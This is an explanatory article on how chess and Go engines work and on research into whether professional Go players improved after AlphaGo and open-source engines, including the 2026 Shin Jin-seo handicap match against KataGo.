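# What people learn from game programs stronger than themselves, and whether people or machines should judge new ideas

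## What do chess and Go players use superhuman programs for?

A game engine is a program that plays a board game and scores its positions and moves. Chess and Go engines are superhuman, meaning that they reliably beat the best human player on equal terms. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. People still play both games against each other. The rules forbid them to consult an engine during a serious game, but nearly everybody does between games. The technology site TechSpot calls engines non-negotiable for every serious player, from casual users of chess websites to world champions.

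Players have trained this way long enough that we can ask whether it has made them stronger or made them rely on a machine for things they used to do themselves. We can also ask how people and engines should work together on new ideas. A person can think of a move and have the engine check it, or the engine can suggest a move and a person can decide what to make of it. It isn't obvious which arrangement works better. Both questions depend on what an engine does and what its numbers mean.

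### How an engine picks a move

The best-known chess engine is Stockfish, which volunteers develop and give away. Like most engines, it combines a search with an evaluation. The search runs through the possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. The evaluation gives a number to the position at the end of each sequence of moves, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. The engine then uses a method called minimax, which works backwards from these numbers, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself.

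Suppose White has two candidate moves. After the first, Black has one reply that leaves the score at +2 and another that leaves it at −1. After the second, Black's replies lead to +0.3 or +0.5. Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so the first move is worth −1 and the second is worth +0.3, and the engine plays the second.

After doing this to a certain depth, the engine starts again one half-move deeper. The number of lines grows very quickly with depth, because White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game and usually more later on. Stockfish's developers estimate in their FAQ that an engine examining every line would stall at a depth of eight or ten half-moves, even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish therefore prunes its search. It drops branches that look bad, though it returns to some of them on a later pass, searches doubtful ones less deeply, and follows forcing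 moves such as checks further than the rest. At a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 followed about 1.5 moves on average at each step. That makes roughly 640 million positions (1.5 to the 50th power), which take a few minutes to search, whereas following thirty moves at each step would give a 74-digit number of positions. Because it prunes, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a full search would have found.

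Stockfish's programmers used to write its evaluation by hand, using rules about factors such as material and king safety. They added a neural network in 2020 and removed the hand-written rules in 2023. For the current release, Stockfish 19, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that another engine's network had scored. Nobody wrote down the reasons behind the scores Stockfish's network gives, which matters a lot to anyone who hopes to learn from them.

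Go programs need more selective methods than chess programs because a player has around 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* describes the two neural networks used by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program and the first to beat a top professional. A "policy network" selected promising moves, a "value network" predicted who would win from the resulting position, and a search procedure combined the two.

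### What the score means

A player who puts a position into an engine gets back a ranked list of moves, each with a score and the best continuation the engine found. Stockfish can show one move or several, but showing several weakens its first choice because the program uses some of its computation on the others. Chess sites work out their own labels for moves, such as "blunder" or "brilliant", from the scores.

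In Go, the score is usually a win rate, the engine's estimate of a side's chance of winning from the position. Chess engines give it in pawns or hundredths of a pawn, called centipawns. A score of +1.00 used to mean an advantage worth about one pawn. In version 15.1, released in December 2022, the Stockfish developers tied the score to the likelihood of winning instead, so +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning and 0.00 means an almost certain draw.

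Those percentages describe games of about a minute a side between two equal copies of Stockfish. People are another matter. The free chess site Lichess converts centipawns into a win percentage with a gentler curve, which a post on its forum, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, contrasts with Stockfish's. In simplified form it is

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

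At +1.00 this gives 59%. For a like-for-like comparison, Stockfish's score can be converted to the unit used by AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which notes from the University at Buffalo define as the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. On Stockfish's own scale, +1.00 means about half wins and nearly half draws, which gives about 75%. The gap between 59% and 75% is what one would expect if human players fail to hold on to their advantage in good positions. Stockfish's developers also warn that the odds depend on the opponent and the time available.

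Researchers often measure the quality of a person's decisions by how far the win rate of each move falls below that of the engine's best move. These win rates are for a game between engines, so a move that lowers the win rate by five points may reduce the player's chances against a human opponent by less, or not at all.

### From Deep Blue to an engine on every desk

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½. Murray Campbell, an IBM researcher who helped build Deep Blue, recalls in Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance* that it took decades of work to get that far. The gap between programs and people then widened quickly. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-highest-rated player, started two games against the program Stockfish with an extra pawn. He drew one and lost the other.

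Programs took longer to beat top players at Go than at chess. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the South Korean winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. Lee retired in 2019.

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, so at first professionals could study its published games but could not use it to analyze other positions. In late 2017, volunteers released Leela Zero, an open-source Go program built on the method DeepMind had published. Leela Chess Zero followed for chess in 2018 and KataGo for Go in 2019. From then on, a player with a good graphics card could enter any position into a superhuman program and see which move it would play and how much worse it rated each alternative.

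In chess, Elo ratings put a number on the distance. An Elo rating is a measure of playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score, with a win counting one point and a draw half. If D is the difference, the weaker player should score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game. For a gap of 800 points the exponent is 2, the denominator is 101, and the expected score is just under 0.01. The weaker player would collect one point in about a hundred games, from two draws, say, and otherwise lose every time.

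The present gap is slightly larger, at about 849 points. TechSpot puts Stockfish at about 3653. Magnus Carlsen leads the international chess federation's December 2026 list with 2804, according to Sportal.bg's Bulgarian report *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*. With that gap, Carlsen would be expected to score one point in roughly 134 games against Stockfish.

The third digit is unreliable, because engines earn their ratings against other engines and people earn theirs against people, so nothing ties the two scales together. Even among engines, ratings depend on the pool of opponents and the starting positions. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for forms of chess that shuffle the pieces at the start. A difference that large changes a much weaker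 player's expected score more than fourfold. Stockfish's developers think it has become almost impossible to establish a rating on the human scale, since a person would have to play the engine until they had a handful of draws and wins, which by the formula above would take hundreds of games. In 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core computer, could play level with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds against two hours.

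### Three ways to use one

The simplest use is as a practice opponent. An engine is available at any hour, but few people gain much from losing nearly every game, so players commonly lower its strength.

Players can also use an engine as a machine tester, a program that evaluates a person's own ideas. The player supplies a move or a plan and the engine returns a score. Players do this when they review a finished game, because the engine is scoring moves they have already chosen. Top players also do it in much of their opening preparation, where they now look for moves that the engine scores slightly lower but that are unfamiliar to the opponent. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, the 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered a very old opening, the Ruy Lopez, with a move that engines had long given a lower score. The grandmaster Peter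 Leko, commenting live, had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think for himself from then on, and lost.

Finally, players use engines as a source of new patterns. They start with no idea of their own and look at what the engine prefers, hoping to find something no person has proposed. This hope was part of the excitement when Leela Chess Zero appeared, having learned only from games against itself. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* asked whether a program free of human habits might come up with new concepts.

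These uses overlap. A player who enters a move to test it also sees the engine's better move listed just above, and so gets a suggestion along with an evaluation. Records of who owned an engine, or of when engines became available, therefore cannot show by themselves which use players learned from.

### Skill, assisted performance and dependence

Here, skill means how well a person performs without the machine, and assisted performance means how well they perform with its help. Dependence means having less skill than one would have had with less machine help or a different kind of help.

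According to TechSpot, the German grandmaster and trainer Jan Gustafsson calls following an engine without question "hitting spacebar", after the key that makes the software play the engine's top move. A club player who studies openings this way every evening might play far better moves at the desk than a year ago, when they worked them out alone. But their own skill could decline because they have stopped calculating. If an opponent at a weekend tournament then leaves the prepared line on move 12, the player has to calculate without recent practice and could lose without understanding why.

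Suppose a player could solve 60 of 100 test positions alone a year ago, and now solves 98 with the engine and 55 without it. Suppose also that the player would now solve 70 alone if they had spent the year trying each position before checking it with the engine. The player's dependence is then 15 positions, the difference between 70 and 55, even though their unaided score fell by only five. If their unaided score had instead risen to 65, they would have improved but would still be dependent by five positions. Detecting this dependence requires a comparison with people who practised in another way, because comparing players before and after engines arrived shows only how scores changed.

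Masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with an engine. These moves count as skill under the definition because the players have no machine with them during the game, but an engine did much of the analysis weeks earlier. Better opening moves are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than better moves later in the game.

### Who proposes and who decides

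People and machines can divide the work of finding new ideas in two ways. People can propose ideas and test them with machines, as when a grandmaster prepares a surprise move and uses a program to check how much it weakens their position. Alternatively, a program can produce a machine-found pattern, meaning a regularity, strategy or conjecture that no person had put forward, and a human judge decides whether it is sound, new, understandable or worth using.

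The most famous machine move in chess or Go was AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to limit the territory it can claim. Expert observers at first took it for a mistake. Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply, and the move turned out to decide the game.

A person therefore has little to add to the judgment of a program 800 points stronger about whether a move wins. But an engine's score is based on the best play from both sides and doesn't measure how hard a position is for a fallible opponent, so Praggnanandhaa could not have told from the score whether his surprise would work. Even when an engine tests a move, a person still has to judge how the opponent will handle it.

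Each arrangement also has a drawback that the other avoids. A machine tester can only test what people think of, and a professional who had learned to regard a move like the shoulder hit as an error would never have submitted it. A human judge can consider ideas that people would not think of, but has to assess the work of a far stronger player that gives no reasons. Taken at face value, the ratings put Carlsen as far below Stockfish as a club player rated about 1950 is below Carlsen.

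## Did professional Go players get better after AlphaGo?

Archives hold professional Go games from decades before any program could beat the players, so researchers can score a move from 1950 and a move from 2020 in the same way. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves and found that the quality of opening play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Other research groups have also found a rise. It is less clear how much the improvement helps in a game, and whether players understand more or only remember more.

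### Scoring a move from 1950

The researchers bought a commercial archive, Games of Go on Disk, and used the first 60 moves of each professional game from 1950 to 2021, or roughly 98,000 games. They gave KataGo every position in which a player had had to move and let it choose a move of its own. KataGo then estimated the win rate after its own choice and after the player's, simulating 10,000 game patterns for each decision. From the two win rates the researchers calculated a Decision Quality Index, or DQI:

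DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move would give the player a 52% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 49%, the DQI is 97. A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100, as about 40% of the moves in the data did.

Because the index compares each move with KataGo's choice in the same position, a player who is losing can still score 100. One weakness is that mistakes barely lower a player's chance of winning once a game is nearly decided, since someone with a 99% chance can play a weak move and still have 98%. In the first 60 moves, most games between professionals are probably still open enough that this matters little.

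The professionals of 2020 were mostly different people from those of 1950, so a simple average could rise just because stronger players had replaced weaker ones. To prevent this, Shin and colleagues used player fixed effects, which means their model estimates a normal level for each player and measures how far players were above or below it each year. If one player always scores 97 and another always scores 95, the group's average rises when the weaker one retires, but the yearly trend stays flat because neither player has changed.

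This adjustment also limits what we can conclude from a flat trend. If each generation started its career a little stronger than the last and then stayed at that level, the player effects would absorb all the progress and the trend would still be flat. A flat trend therefore means that individual professionals seldom improved on their own earlier openings, but it doesn't rule out progress between generations. A rising trend is more informative, because newcomers can't produce it just by being better than the players they replace.

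### Sixty-six flat years and a rise

The yearly estimates stay close to their 1950 level until 2016. They climb steeply after AlphaGo's victory that year and the release of strong programs in 2017, and monthly estimates show the same pattern. The researchers had expected more improvement in the earlier decades. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) reports that professionals in those decades studied by reviewing top players' tournament games and discussing them with one another. Over 66 years, this kind of study did little to improve a typical player's first 60 moves, as scored by KataGo.

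One small exception may be the first ten moves, where quality seems to have risen slightly during the 1980s and then fallen again. Shin and colleagues suggest that players of the time may have found better openings but dropped them because they couldn't tell how good the openings were. This is a guess about a faint pattern, but if it is right, those players already had good ideas and lacked a way to test them.

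### Ordinary moves and novel moves

To measure the rise, the researchers ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors raises or lowers the DQI. One factor was whether a move was played before or after superhuman programs arrived. Another was whether the move was novel, meaning the first in its game to create a sequence never recorded before. For example, if a game's first nine moves match those of an older game but its first ten match none, the tenth is the novel move. The regression also accounted for the player and the move number, since a good fifth move is easier to find than a good thirtieth.

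Leaving out the player and move-number terms, the result is

DQI = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × After × Novel.

"After" is 1 for a move from the period of superhuman programs and 0 for an earlier one. "Novel" is 1 for a novel move and 0 for any other. Taking an ordinary move from the earlier period as zero, the formula gives these values:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
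| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
| Novel minus ordinary | −0.608 | −0.093 | +0.515 |

Before strong Go programs appeared, a move that departed from known sequences was about 0.6 points worse than an ordinary move. Afterwards, the gap was less than 0.1 points. Novel moves improved almost twice as much as ordinary ones because they had been worse to begin with.

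On these figures, novel moves are still slightly worse than ordinary ones. The paper's abstract describes them as having become "associated with higher decision quality", which a reader could easily take to mean that they are now better. The remaining deficit of 0.093 is small but unlikely to be due to sampling error. The standard errors of the two numbers behind it are 0.012 and 0.021, so its own standard error can't be more than about 0.034, and the deficit is at least 2.7 times that.

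The paper's title also gives novelty a larger role than the regression can support. Each game has only one novel move. If 59 moves improve by 0.598 and one improves by 1.113, the average improvement is 0.607, and the novel move contributes about 3% of it. Novelty might have helped indirectly. Every move after the novel one also belongs to a sequence not found in the archive, but the regression counts it as ordinary. If new openings led to positions that professionals handled better, the benefit would appear among the ordinary moves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

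They did find that players began to leave known sequences earlier. Their Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of the novel move, so a game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50. For decades the index tended to fall, because each year's games add to the archive and a player has to go further to reach something unrecorded. After 2016 it rose sharply, and professionals lost less by playing new moves, though this alone doesn't show whether their openings as a whole became more varied.

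### What 0.6 points are worth

One unit of DQI is one percentage point of win rate, as estimated by KataGo. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a professional who improved by 0.6 points per move would gain about 18 points by move 60 against a formerly equal opponent who had not improved. KataGo would then estimate the professional's chance of winning at roughly 68%. This calculation is approximate because the effect of a mistake on win rate varies with the stage of the game. In practice, the opponent has usually been studying too, and if both players improve by the same amount, their results against each other don't change.

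The gain looks modest compared with the gap that remains between professionals and the engine. Shin, Kim and Kim scored about 1.3 million moves from whole games played by 357 Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. The average move was 3.49 percentage points worse than the engine's choice, and the median move was 1.68 points worse. An improvement of 0.6 points is about a sixth of the average loss. It is probably a larger share of the loss in the opening, because these players lost less on early moves than on moves in the middle of the game.

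### Did players only memorise engine moves?

A player who memorizes an engine's moves and repeats them in a game will score well without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorization could explain the rise.

One test excluded every move that matched KataGo's choice, which left about 60% of the data. The quality of the remaining moves rose similarly after 2016, so players had not only been copying KataGo's top choices, but they could have been copying other good moves. For example, a professional who trained with Leela Zero may have learned a move that KataGo ranks second and rates almost as highly as its first choice. The test can't distinguish such a move from one the player worked out alone.

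The researchers also looked at later stages of the game. More than half of all novel moves come before move 10, and by move 21 the sequence of moves is new in 99% of games. A player at move 30 is therefore very likely facing a previously unrecorded board, and the researchers argue that players could not feasibly have memorised the best move for it. When they divided the 60 moves into blocks of ten, they found improvement in moves 21 to 50 as well as in moves 1 to 20, but they don't report any for the last ten.

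The problem with this argument is that Go players memorise joseki, which are standard sequences for one corner, rather than whole boards. A joseki can run to dozens of moves, and a player can recall it even if the other three corners match nothing in the archive. A new position at move 30 may well contain a corner that both players have memorised.

In another test, the researchers picked games in which the players had followed KataGo's choices until one of them deviated, and they scored the opponent's next move. Someone who had memorised only the engine's line would not have prepared that reply. These replies had also improved. But professionals can also learn the engine's answers to common human mistakes. Only about 40% of moves match KataGo's choice, so many of the deviations probably happen within the first few moves, where the positions are familiar and a reply is easy to prepare.

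Players might have learned the new moves from engines in private study, so Shin and colleagues ran two further tests. They first removed novel moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the remaining ones also came earlier in the game after 2016. They then added 600,000 moves from an engine's games against itself, dating them just before superhuman programs arrived, so that any move found there would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed. However, 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each. Hundreds of professionals analysing their favourite openings with engines for years will have looked at many lines outside that sample.

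The researchers conclude that memorisation can't be the only explanation. Their tests support this if memorisation means learning complete engine games by rote, since players who had done only that would not have produced these results. But a player who had memorised many corner sequences, second-best moves and answers to common mistakes could pass every test while understanding little more than before. Most professionals presumably memorised some moves and also came to understand the game better, but their game records give no obvious way to tell how much of each they did.

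### No comparison group, and only the opening

Superhuman programs became available to all professionals at about the same time, so the yearly averages can't be compared with those of professionals who didn't have them. Something else might also have changed then, such as how professionals trained together or which tournaments they entered.

The timing makes most alternative explanations unlikely. After 66 nearly flat years, the rise began within about two years of AlphaGo's victory, and a gradual change in the profession is unlikely to produce such a sudden break. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found a break at a similar point, with little change until a free engine appeared in 2017. Quality then improved by over half a percentage point within a year, and the improvement levelled off at about two points in less than two years. That is more than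 three times the 0.598 in the regression, which averages over the whole later period, including the first months, when players had had little time to learn. The review also describes a comparison that is much better evidence about the cause than any long series of averages. Korean players who had no access to the engine during army service did not improve significantly.

Cheating can't account for much of the rise either, because the rise began years before the pandemic moved play online. Shin, Kim and Kim mention reports of professionals consulting engines during matches, particularly after that move, and they detected one such case with their own measure.

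A more serious limitation is that Shin and colleagues analyzed only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work by two of them suggested that players had learned from engines mainly in the early part of the game. Games in the Korean data last 216 moves on average, so the first 60 are little more than a quarter of a game. They are also the moves a player can best prepare at home. The hardest part is the fighting that follows, when groups of stones threaten one another and each move affects several groups. The Korean players' average losses were greatest in this part. The study supports the claim that professionals now play better openings, but it provides no evidence that they also fight or finish games better than they did in 2015.

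### Can an engine grade people who study with engines?

Professionals learn from KataGo, and this study also uses it to score their play. Players who train with engines start to play like them, and an engine will tend to rate such moves highly. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites work that replayed 300 years of human games and compared the moves with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. The human moves matched the program's choices more often over time, and the match rate rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available.

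A higher DQI could therefore reflect imitation without making a player stronger against people. A professional might once have liked a solid corner move that KataGo marks down by one point because a perfect opponent could exploit it 80 moves later. If no human opponent could do this, the professional would gain one point of DQI by giving up the move but win no more games. The professional could even lose more games if KataGo's preferred move leads to complications that the professional, unlike KataGo, can't handle.

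Shin, Kim and Kim argue that the program used to judge moves has to be superhuman. An engine no better than the players could not give an authoritative ranking of their moves, or detect an improvement beyond its own level. That is a good reason to prefer KataGo to a panel of professionals. Nor have players' scores risen only because they agree with KataGo more often, since the moves that differ from its choice have improved as well. But KataGo scores those moves too, so if its evaluation is biased towards certain shapes for reasons that don't matter in games between people, the moves with those shapes will also score too high.

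Elo ratings can't show whether professionals as a group got better after AlphaGo. They are only relative, as *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* explains, so if every professional became 100 points stronger overnight, they would still beat one another as often as before and no rating would change. Games against an engine on equal terms would not help much either. No human Go player has passed 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. With that gap, the Elo formula gives the person about one win in 1,600 games. A player 100 points stronger would win about one in 900, and nobody could play enough games to notice the difference. A handicap brings the two sides close enough for people to win sometimes.

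### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three handicap games against KataGo in Seoul. He began each game with two black stones on the board, and KataGo moved first. Black normally starts with a single stone, so this amounts to roughly one extra move, as Lantz explains in *go lives*. By engine estimates, the handicap put him about 18.5 points of territory ahead, with a 99% chance of winning.

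Shin Jin-seo had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to 경향신문's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*. The organisers also stopped it from calculating while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Even under these limits, KataGo could calculate about 26,000 variations per move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

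Shin Jin-seo resigned the first game against KataGo on 17 July after 245 moves. He won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July, in 290 moves, and the deciding game by 11.5 points on 21 July, in 221. These margins come from counting territory on the board, so they don't depend on KataGo's evaluation of the moves. If Shin's head start was worth 18.5 points, as estimated, KataGo recovered 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third, but each game ended before it caught up. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes Shin as saying that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. A strong human giving a handicap would try to set traps, so Shin's two wins may be partly due to how KataGo plays when it is losing.

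The series also illustrates how poorly an engine's win rate predicts a person's results. Shin Jin-seo started every game at 99% and lost one of the three. 김 (2026), in *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리*, reports that KataGo had won practically all its practice games against other professionals who started with two stones, and had beaten many who started with three and even some who started with four. If a person can start at 99% and lose nearly every time, a gain of 0.6 DQI points can't be read as 0.6 more wins in a hundred games.

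In his 4.5-point win over KataGo, Shin Jin-seo steered play into a long joseki that professionals know from engines, and the two sides played 53 moves in about five minutes. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he wanted to settle a quarter of the board early and leave KataGo less room for complications. A top player can evidently reproduce a prepared sequence past move 50, which weakens the argument that good moves after the twentieth can't come from memory. We can't tell from one carefully prepared game how often this happens in ordinary tournaments.

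In the deciding game, Shin Jin-seo had a reply to KataGo's first move that had worked very well in his preparation, but he thought for almost two and a half minutes and played something else. He told 경향신문 that he wanted to take a new path. He said that KataGo would have known that path and he did not. It was the most one-sided of the three games, and his win rate never fell below 95%. He won one game with a memorised engine sequence and another after leaving his preparation at the first move, although he had a large lead to protect in both.

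We can't tell from this whether professionals are stronger than they were before AlphaGo. We would need results from professionals who played KataGo under the same conditions before 2016, when it did not exist. The official matches of that period, Lee Sedol's and the one that the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost 0–3 in 2017, were even games against AlphaGo. The practice games that 김 describes are a poor substitute, because nobody has published their number or conditions, and KataGo's opponents had grown up with engines or had years to learn from them. Shin Jin-seo may have done better because he is the best player in the world, or because he spent months studying this one opponent. Before the match he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice with two stones.

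Three games is also a small sample. Someone who wins only one such game in five would still win at least two out of three about 10% of the time. Shin Jin-seo said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same handicap. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, believes that even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of training with engines. His opinion deserves some weight because he has watched the whole change from inside the profession, but the match could not test it.

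## What did Go players learn from, and who gained most?

For the nineteen months between AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, professional Go players had only AlphaGo's published games to learn from, including 50 games against itself that DeepMind published in May 2017. They argued over why AlphaGo had played as it did. Shin, Kim and Kim compared professionals' play before AlphaGo's victory, during those nineteen months, and after Leela Zero's release to find out whether people can learn from a stronger player's moves alone or also need to see the analysis.

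### Moves without analysis

Their measure, the Human-AI Gap, is 100 minus the DQI, so a DQI of 97 is a gap of 3. It gives the percentage points of win rate that a move loses compared with the choice of the engine, Leela Zero. The gap distinguishes a near-perfect alternative from a blunder, which a count of how often players match the engine would not.

To check the measure, the researchers compared winners with losers over the first 150 moves. The average gap was 3.43 points for winners' moves and 3.88 for losers' moves. This result was almost guaranteed, because a player's win rate falls by what they give up and rises by what their opponent gives up, so whoever ends up ahead must have given up less. The check confirms that Leela Zero can identify who is winning, but it is weak evidence that a small loss on move 20 matters in a game between people.

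The gap between professionals' play and the engine's hardly changed from AlphaGo's victory to the release of Leela Zero. After the release it fell sharply, but only in the first 50 moves. From move 50 to about move 140, professionals played no closer to the engine than they had before AlphaGo. They lose the most in this part of the game, so they also have the most to learn there. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from a program's reasoning and little from watching what it does.

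The timing fits this conclusion but doesn't show that analysis was the cause. Until October 2017, professionals had only a hundred or so AlphaGo games to study, and none started from a position a professional had chosen. Afterwards they could get a program's move in as many positions as they liked. They had also had more time to get used to an unfamiliar style of play. Players might have learned nearly as much from a program that showed only its chosen move in any position, without a score. To find out, researchers would have to give some players that program and others the full analysis.

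### Players in military service

South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before the age of 29. Professional Go players who were serving when strong programs appeared spent nearly all their time on base, had no powerful computer and could play in at most one tournament a month. Shin, Kim and Kim used those who had gone without access to the programs for at least six months as a comparison group. This makes the episode a natural experiment, in which an outside event gives only some people access to a tool.

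The soldiers' gap showed no significant change. Once open programs were available, the other players reduced their gap by 0.278 points more than the soldiers did, with a standard error of 0.094. In the earlier months, when players had only AlphaGo's games, the difference was 0.076 points, with a standard error of 0.133. The researchers treat this as no effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.34 points to a deterioration of 0.18, which includes the 0.278 they found later. The comparison with the soldiers is good evidence that access to engines helped. The evidence on whether moves alone helped less comes mainly from the timing of the general improvement.

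Army life might have held the soldiers back for other reasons, so the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before any strong program existed. They found no significant difference between these players and those who did not serve. But with a standard error of 0.090, this test would have detected an effect of 0.18 points, nearly two thirds of the effect they attribute to engines, only about half the time. Soldiers in 2018 were also away from colleagues who were studying with engines, so they may have lacked those colleagues' explanations as well as the engines themselves.

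### How large the gain was

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, analysed the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 major professional games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves. Before strong programs became available, players' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than Leela Zero's choice. After allowing for who was playing whom, they found that this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%, once the programs were available. That is slightly more than the 0.598 points in the long series on the first 60 moves, but much less than the two points that the review *Computers and chess masters* reports for the same team's work.

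The average conceals a steady climb. If the first quarter of 2015 is quarter 1, the gain in quarter t, over and above a slight upward trend that already existed, is

gain = 0.116 × t − 1.007.

This gives 0.15 points for the second quarter of 2017 (t = 10) and 1.31 points for the last quarter of 2019 (t = 20). Players were evidently still improving almost three years after the first strong program came out.

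Choi and colleagues date the change from February 2017, when Leela, the predecessor of Leela Zero, adopted a method similar to AlphaGo's. Shin, Kim and Kim date it from October. The quarterly estimates in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the conference draft of the Choi study, fit the later date better. Compared with the start of 2017, players under 28 gained an average of 0.12 points on older players over the rest of that year, and 0.29 points in 2018. Chinese and South Korean players gained 0.09 points on Japanese players in the rest of 2017 and 0.30 in 2018. Leela Zero was improving quickly at the time because users were lending their graphics cards to train it.

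### Many small improvements

Choi and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to fewer and smaller mistakes. They count an error when a player's win rate falls by at least ten percentage points from one of the player's moves to the next, and they call the largest such fall in a game the critical mistake. Errors became 33.7% less frequent, and the average critical mistake became 21.9% smaller. In the draft's regressions, these reductions were 0.055 errors per player per game and 1.43 percentage points, which implies that a player went from about one error every six games to one every nine. These counts must refer to the opening, since professionals make many more large mistakes over a whole game.

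These changes are small compared with the total improvement. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so a gain of 0.756 points per move adds up to about 11 points. The smaller critical mistake accounts for 1.4 of those points, or about an eighth. Most of the improvement must have come from many slightly better moves. We would expect this if players had learned better standard openings, but not if they had mainly stopped blundering.

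The draft also reports how much more younger players improved than older ones over the first 30 moves, the first 60, and so on. Subtracting one total from the next gives a figure for each stage of the game:

| Moves | Extra gain of younger players (points per move) |
|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0.209 |
| 31–60 | 0.157 |
| 61–90 | 0.141 |
| 91–120 | 0.117 |

The last figure is approximate because some games had ended by then. The younger players' advantage is largest in the opening, but more than half of it remains between moves 91 and 120. This is hard to reconcile with Shin, Kim and Kim's finding that play after move 50 did not improve. The players in that study were all Korean, which may explain part of the difference. Younger players may also have got better at the middle of the game while older ones got worse, which might have happened without engines as both groups aged.

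Choi and colleagues attribute the larger gains in the opening to uncertainty. Early in a game, players have the most possible moves and are least able to judge them, so they can learn the most from an engine. The draft also suggests repetition, since someone who plays 100 practice games against an engine will see similar openings 100 times but each later position only once. The published version leaves this out. I think it should have stayed, because uncertainty can't explain the pattern by itself. Players' losses are largest in the middle of the game, so if engines helped most where people judge worst, the middle should have improved most.

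### What an engine's analysis explains

Lizzie, one of the tools built around Leela Zero, displays the engine's candidate moves, win rates and expected replies on the board. A player who disagrees can enter a different move and see how the engine would respond and how many points the move loses. Shin, Kim and Kim call this the program's reasoning process, but Choi and colleagues say that players learn from the program whether a choice is good or poor, but not why.

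In a fight between groups of stones, an engine's predicted replies can show why one move is better than another. Suppose a player wants to extend along the side, but the engine recommends connecting two groups. The player enters the extension, and the engine answers with a cut that captures six stones a few moves later. The player can now explain what was wrong with the extension.

An opening move is harder to explain this way. Suppose the engine gives one corner move a 52% chance of winning and another 49%, and shows the next ten moves after each. At the end of both lines, the board is still nearly empty and the percentages are unchanged. The player knows which move is better and by how much, but to learn why, they would have to explain why one resulting position is better than the other, which is no easier than the original problem.

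Yet professionals improved most in the opening, where this kind of analysis explains least. That counts against the idea that they needed to see the program's reasons. Scores may be enough if a player sees thousands of them for recurring positions. Even top players do not understand all of the program's moves, according to an MIT Technology Review article that towforce (2026) quotes on a chess forum. One of them, Kim, says in the article that the program seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension".

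### Who gained most

Nobody recorded how much each professional used an engine, so the Choi study had to use age and nationality as stand-ins. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025), the University at Albany's announcement of the study, says the findings "proved" that AI helps people learn, which is too strong a claim for such indirect evidence.

Choi and colleagues split the players at the median age, about 27. The younger half improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than the older half, depending on what else the model included. With three age groups instead of two, the youngest third improved by 0.34 points more than the oldest, and the middle third by 0.25 points more than the oldest. The researchers suggest that older players trust algorithms less and have less experience with new technology, but they measured neither. An obvious alternative explanation is that many of the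 younger players were still developing. The quarterly estimates count against this, at least for the opening, because younger players were not gaining on older ones in the quarters before strong programs appeared.

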